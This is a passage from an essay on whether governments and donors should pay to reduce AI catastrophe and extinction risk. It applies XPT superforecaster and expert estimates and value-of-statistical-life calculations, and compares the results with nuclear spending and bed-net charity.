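Spending a little more on AI safety passes this test according to the XPT participants, since both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 extra researchers. The superforecasters preferred to prioritize reducing nuclear risk when starting from nothing, but a risk can deserve the next dollar because little has been spent on it, even if it deserves less in total. According to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, Ord estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, while the United States alone had spent $5.2 billion on nuclear threat reduction in 2008.

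Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, provide a method for larger sums. They use the value of a statistical life, which US agencies calculate from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the Department of Transportation's lowest figure of about $7 million per life. If the whole benefit is counted at the end of the decade and discounted by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion.

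The package passes, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They also rely on Ord's figures, including his 10% for AI, which an outsider who trusts the superforecasters might reject.

The AI part of the package can be tested separately, because Shulman and Thornley estimate that AI safety and governance would cost at most $10 billion. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of the population, the minimum under the XPT's definition, then on their assumptions the $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about 0.0085 percentage points. The superforecasters gave AI catastrophe a 0.73% chance by 2050. Spread evenly over 28 years, that is 0.26 points a decade, so the spending would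 have to remove about 3% of the risk. The experts' estimate of 5% is 1.8 points a decade, so the spending would have to remove only about 0.5%. The even spread overstates the case for acting now, because superforecasters put almost none of the risk before 2030. Still, a programme that couldn't remove 3% of the risk would be a poor one, whichever estimate is right.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies the same method to the superforecasters' estimates for longer periods. Its writer says nobody has checked the calculations, but the main AI figures are easy to reproduce. The table shows how much cutting each risk by a hundredth (from 1% to 0.99%, for example) would be worth to the US government, valuing each life at $7 million and using a 3% discount rate. The experts' column scales up the forecasters' values in proportion to the two groups' medians.

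| Risk to reduce | At the superforecasters' median | At the AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | $8.4 billion | $58 billion |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | $5.9 billion | $33 billion |
| AI extinction by 2050 | $3.4 billion | $125 billion |
| AI extinction by 2100 | $10.5 billion | $83 billion |

The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The method treats every death as happening at the end of its period, which is why some values for 2050 are higher than those for 2100. It counts only people who would die, not people who would never be born.

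Even the smallest value in the table is many times what the world spent on AI risk in 2020, although spending has probably grown since. The eightfold gap between the groups' estimates hardly matters to a government deciding whether to fund safety research at all, but it matters much more for expensive measures. Suppose that slowing AI development would cost the United States $100 billion today. For the risk of extinction by 2100 to justify that cost, the slowdown would have to remove nearly a tenth of the risk using the superforecasters' estimate, about one eightieth using the experts', and about a fiftieth using a pooled estimate of 1.7%. Neither group estimated whether a slowdown would reduce the risk by that much.

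Donors face a stricter test than governments because they have cheaper ways to save lives. One reader of the calculation used a cost of about $5,000 a life for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. On the superforecasters' figure, cutting the risk of AI extinction by 2100 by a hundredth saves about 393,000 lives worldwide on average, which would cost about $2 billion through bed nets. On the experts' figure, it saves about 3.1 million lives, which would cost $15.5 billion. These sums ignore discounting. A project that achieves the cut for $5 billion would save lives for less than bed nets if the experts are right, but for more if the superforecasters are. A donor who cares only about people alive today and is considering such a project has to decide how much weight to give each estimate.

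The same thing happens outside AI. The economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) asks whether faster science is worth having if it makes biological catastrophes more likely. It treats the XPT's forecasts as the best available and notes how far the two groups disagree. Rodriguez told Karger that Clancy's results changed a great deal depending on which group's figures he used. Karger replied that such a result should make people uncertain, and that finding this out was the most useful thing to do with the forecasts.

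Some decisions depend on the absolute level of risk, not on ratios. If a government won't tolerate more than a 5% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity this century, the superforecasters' 2.13% is within its limit, but the experts' 12% is above it. If the limit is 1%, both estimates are above it, so the disagreement doesn't affect whether the government should act.

The precaution that opened this discussion would remove the whole risk of extinction but sacrifice 1% of everything extinction would destroy, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%. The estimates are close enough to 1% that the verdict depends on the method. With equal weights and no adjustment for the AI results, the weighted average of 1.69% makes the precaution clearly worthwhile, and the log-odds figure of 1.07% only just does. If the superforecasters start with 80% of the weight, both figures are below 1% and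 the precaution is not worthwhile. Counting the AI results as one surprise, at full strength, then raises the weighted average to 1.5% but leaves the log-odds figure at 0.9%.
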